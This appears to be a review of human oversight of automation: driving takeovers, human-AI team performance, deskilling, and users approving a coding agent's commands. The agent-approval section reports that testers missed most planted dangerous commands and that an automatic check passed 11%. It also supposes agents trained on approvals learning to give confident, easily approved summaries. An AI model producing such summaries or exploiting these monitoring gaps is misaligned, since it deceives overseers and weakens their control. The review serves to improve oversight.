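Drivers with little time respond quickly because they have to, and they often brake or swerve too hard. With more time they respond later and usually drive better. A test that scored only reaction time would therefore favour the worse design. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a simulator course of 12 scenarios in which the driver has to understand the situation to choose the right action. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) gave 40 drivers either 3 or 5 seconds to take over and measured the reaction, the manoeuvre and the recovery separately.

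Liang and colleagues describe the time that a car should allow as

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}.$$

In the studies the review compares, the takeover time averages 2.65 seconds and the buffer implied by the recommended budgets averages 6 seconds. Seven seconds is a common budget in experiments, but recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. If the budget is too long, a driver who sees no danger yet may mistake the request for a false alarm. The review proposes that outcomes first improve and then slowly decline as the budget grows, but nobody has yet measured the shape of that curve.

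On real roads, danger can continue to grow after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars controlled speed and steering while the driver supervised. They analysed 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

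Wang and Zhou chose cases where the gap was still shrinking, so the time to collision was likely to fall further. A car 30 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has 6 seconds to a collision, and a second later it has 5 unless it has already slowed down. The decline therefore does not show that the drivers made things worse, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done. The data do show that a test should continue after the switch. It should also start before the switch, because in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off.

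### What simulators leave out

Participants in a simulator can't be hurt in a crash, and they know that a takeover is coming. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) warns that its simulator reaction times may therefore be shorter than those on real roads, where people drive for long periods without having to intervene. Some of its participants could roughly predict the takeover request even after the researchers lengthened the automated stretches.

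The available comparisons suggest the opposite. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes a road study with drivers matched to those in an earlier simulator study. In non-urgent situations, the drivers on the road switched control about 30% faster than those in the simulator. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers give an average of 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds in the research literature, but the drivers and situations differed. Neither comparison covers people who had been idle for hours. A simulator is still the safest place to compare two ways of making a request, but a factory should base the delay in its gate on measurements of its own operators in the middle of an ordinary shift.

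### Do people and AI do better together?

In most experiments outside driving, a person receives advice from an AI and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If a team averages 78%, the baseline averages 80% and the standard deviation is 10 points, $g$ is about −0.2.

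| Comparison | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

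People did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the better of the person and the AI would have done better alone than the two did together. The gain on content-creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

One set of experiments shows that the benefit of combining people and AI can depend on which is better at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In recognising birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two, person or AI, would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. On that assumption, people recognising birds made about two thirds of the improvement they could have made by always choosing correctly between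 their own answer and the AI's. With the reviews, they rejected too much good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These results do not show that a gate is a bad idea, because the person made every final decision in over 95% of the systems. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and they showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out human time. The gate in the first table fails by the comparison's standard because it seats fewer gears than the operator alone, but it saves 80 minutes of work.

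Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the original analysis found no clear loss or gain in its 2022–23 studies alone. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.35$). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and removing outliers reduced the loss to $g = -0.20$. Combinations that divided the work did better, although this was an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways.

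Medical trials fit the pattern too. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy was 75% with conventional resources and 82–85% with an AI system. The AI alone reached 90%, but the difference between it and the clinicians using it was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

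How people work with the AI may explain some of the exceptions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. When people received explanations from the AI and feedback on whether answers were right, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. When people received explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. A gate should therefore show operators how each takeover turned out and, if the test allows a replay, what the arm would have done without it.

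Conversation may also work better than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time. They gained about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, and 16 with a small Llama model, which scored 39%. In a separate dataset with one-way advice, people achieved 21–38% of the gain available from always picking the right source, and did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong. Both language models are old, so these gains may not carry over to current ones. Skill at working with the AI was only moderately correlated with skill at working alone. That finding is probably more durable, and it means the factory's best operator may not be its best supervisor of a robot arm.

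### The hardest moments with the least practice

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that as an automated system becomes more capable, the operator's skill and awareness decline, leaving the operator least prepared when it matters most. If an arm once needed help with 100 gears a day and now needs help with two, the operator gets little practice, and those two are probably the hardest. An operator who seats 95% of all gears may seat only 70% of the ones the arm hands over, so the test should also measure how well the person seats those gears alone.

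The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It covered 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so the patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall. It also covers only three months of exposure in one country.

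*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen doctors worked without the AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
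|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. But the trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

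People can also rely too much on the machine while it is running. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. The factory can test both effects by having operators seat some gears by hand every month and checking whether they notice when the gate's risk reading is wrong.

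### Approving an agent's actions

Software agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, raise the same problem with far more requests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users have to pursue their own goals while checking plans, tool calls and results that appear faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, people approve without looking. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

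Usage data from a coding agent support part of this argument. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, which suggests they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

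To measure attention directly, Anthropic ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent. It replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which Anthropic has since made the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

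| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Letting either the testers or the check block a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added almost nothing. They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed, which were the ones where a second opinion would have been most useful. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approvals do not keep people safe, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

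Anthropic sells the product. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

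People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, that share is over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and their rate of interrupting the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in instead of approving each action. The data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and people who trust the agent may simply be the ones who keep using it.

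Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The right-hand column applies them to the factory.

| Remedy | What it involves | For the arm's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The person forms a view before seeing the machine's | Judge the grip before seeing the risk reading |
| Decision design | Requests only where judgement is necessary, with related ones grouped | One question about a batch of gears instead of twenty |
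| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors and checks on review time | An occasional staged slip |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without the machine | A batch by hand every month |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | An hour of watching, then another job |
| Role design | Competent reviewers who gain nothing from approving | No bonus for gears per hour |

Many of these remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has tested the whole set on AI agents. Some can also work against each other, since extra questions before each approval add to the load that makes people stop reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They also reject the argument that people will adapt, saying that agents are changing too fast for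 that.

Planted errors are the most useful of these remedies for a test because they show directly what people miss. However, it takes many of them to measure an operator's catch rate precisely. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

### Checking a simulated person

Simulated people remain useful because they can practise for thousands of hours and face dangers that no real operator should. But they can make the worse of two gates look better. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attempts go wrong. Gate A catches 36 of them and raises 264 false alarms, while gate B catches 30 and raises 20 false alarms. A simulated operator who fixes 95% of the failures a gate catches rescues 34 attempts with gate A and 28 or 29 with gate B, so A looks better. If real operators stop taking gate A seriously and fix only 60% of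 the failures it catches, they rescue fewer than 22, and B is better.

The simulated person in this example is unrealistic because they do not respond to the gate. Other simulated people react mainly to single actions, unlike the people in the Q-OIL study, or stay equally accurate all day, unlike some real experts. The simulated overseer in the Oversight Game shared the agent's reward, so that test could not show what happens when their rewards differ.

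Simulated people are better when they are based on recordings of real people. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) bases its driver model on measurements of people in the first seconds after a handover in a full-size simulator. Wang and Zhou fitted a braking model to real takeovers and tested it on drivers whose data was not used in the fitting. Its brake response depends mainly on the closing speed divided by the gap. Over five seconds, the median error in the predicted gap was 1.34 m when the model was given the motion of the car ahead and 1.84 m when it had to predict that too. This is a good test of braking, but it does not show whether the model would take over at the right time.

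A factory could check its own simulated operator as follows:

1. Record several operators with the real arm, including long and uneventful sessions. Fit the simulated operator to some of them and keep the others for testing. Splitting the data by step instead would let the model learn each person's habits and then recognise them in the test.
2. Compare whole distributions on the people kept for testing. These should include the delay before a takeover, the problems missed, the quality of corrections and the change from the first hour to the last.
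3. Measure how much the real operators differ from each other. A simulated operator that differs from a real one by no more than another real one does is close enough.
4. Change the gate so that it calls twice as often, and predict what will happen before trying it with people. This tests whether the simulation captures how people adapt, which a good fit to old recordings cannot show.
5. Run the two or three best gates with real operators. If their order differs from the order in simulation, use the simulation to find faults in a gate, but not to choose between gates.
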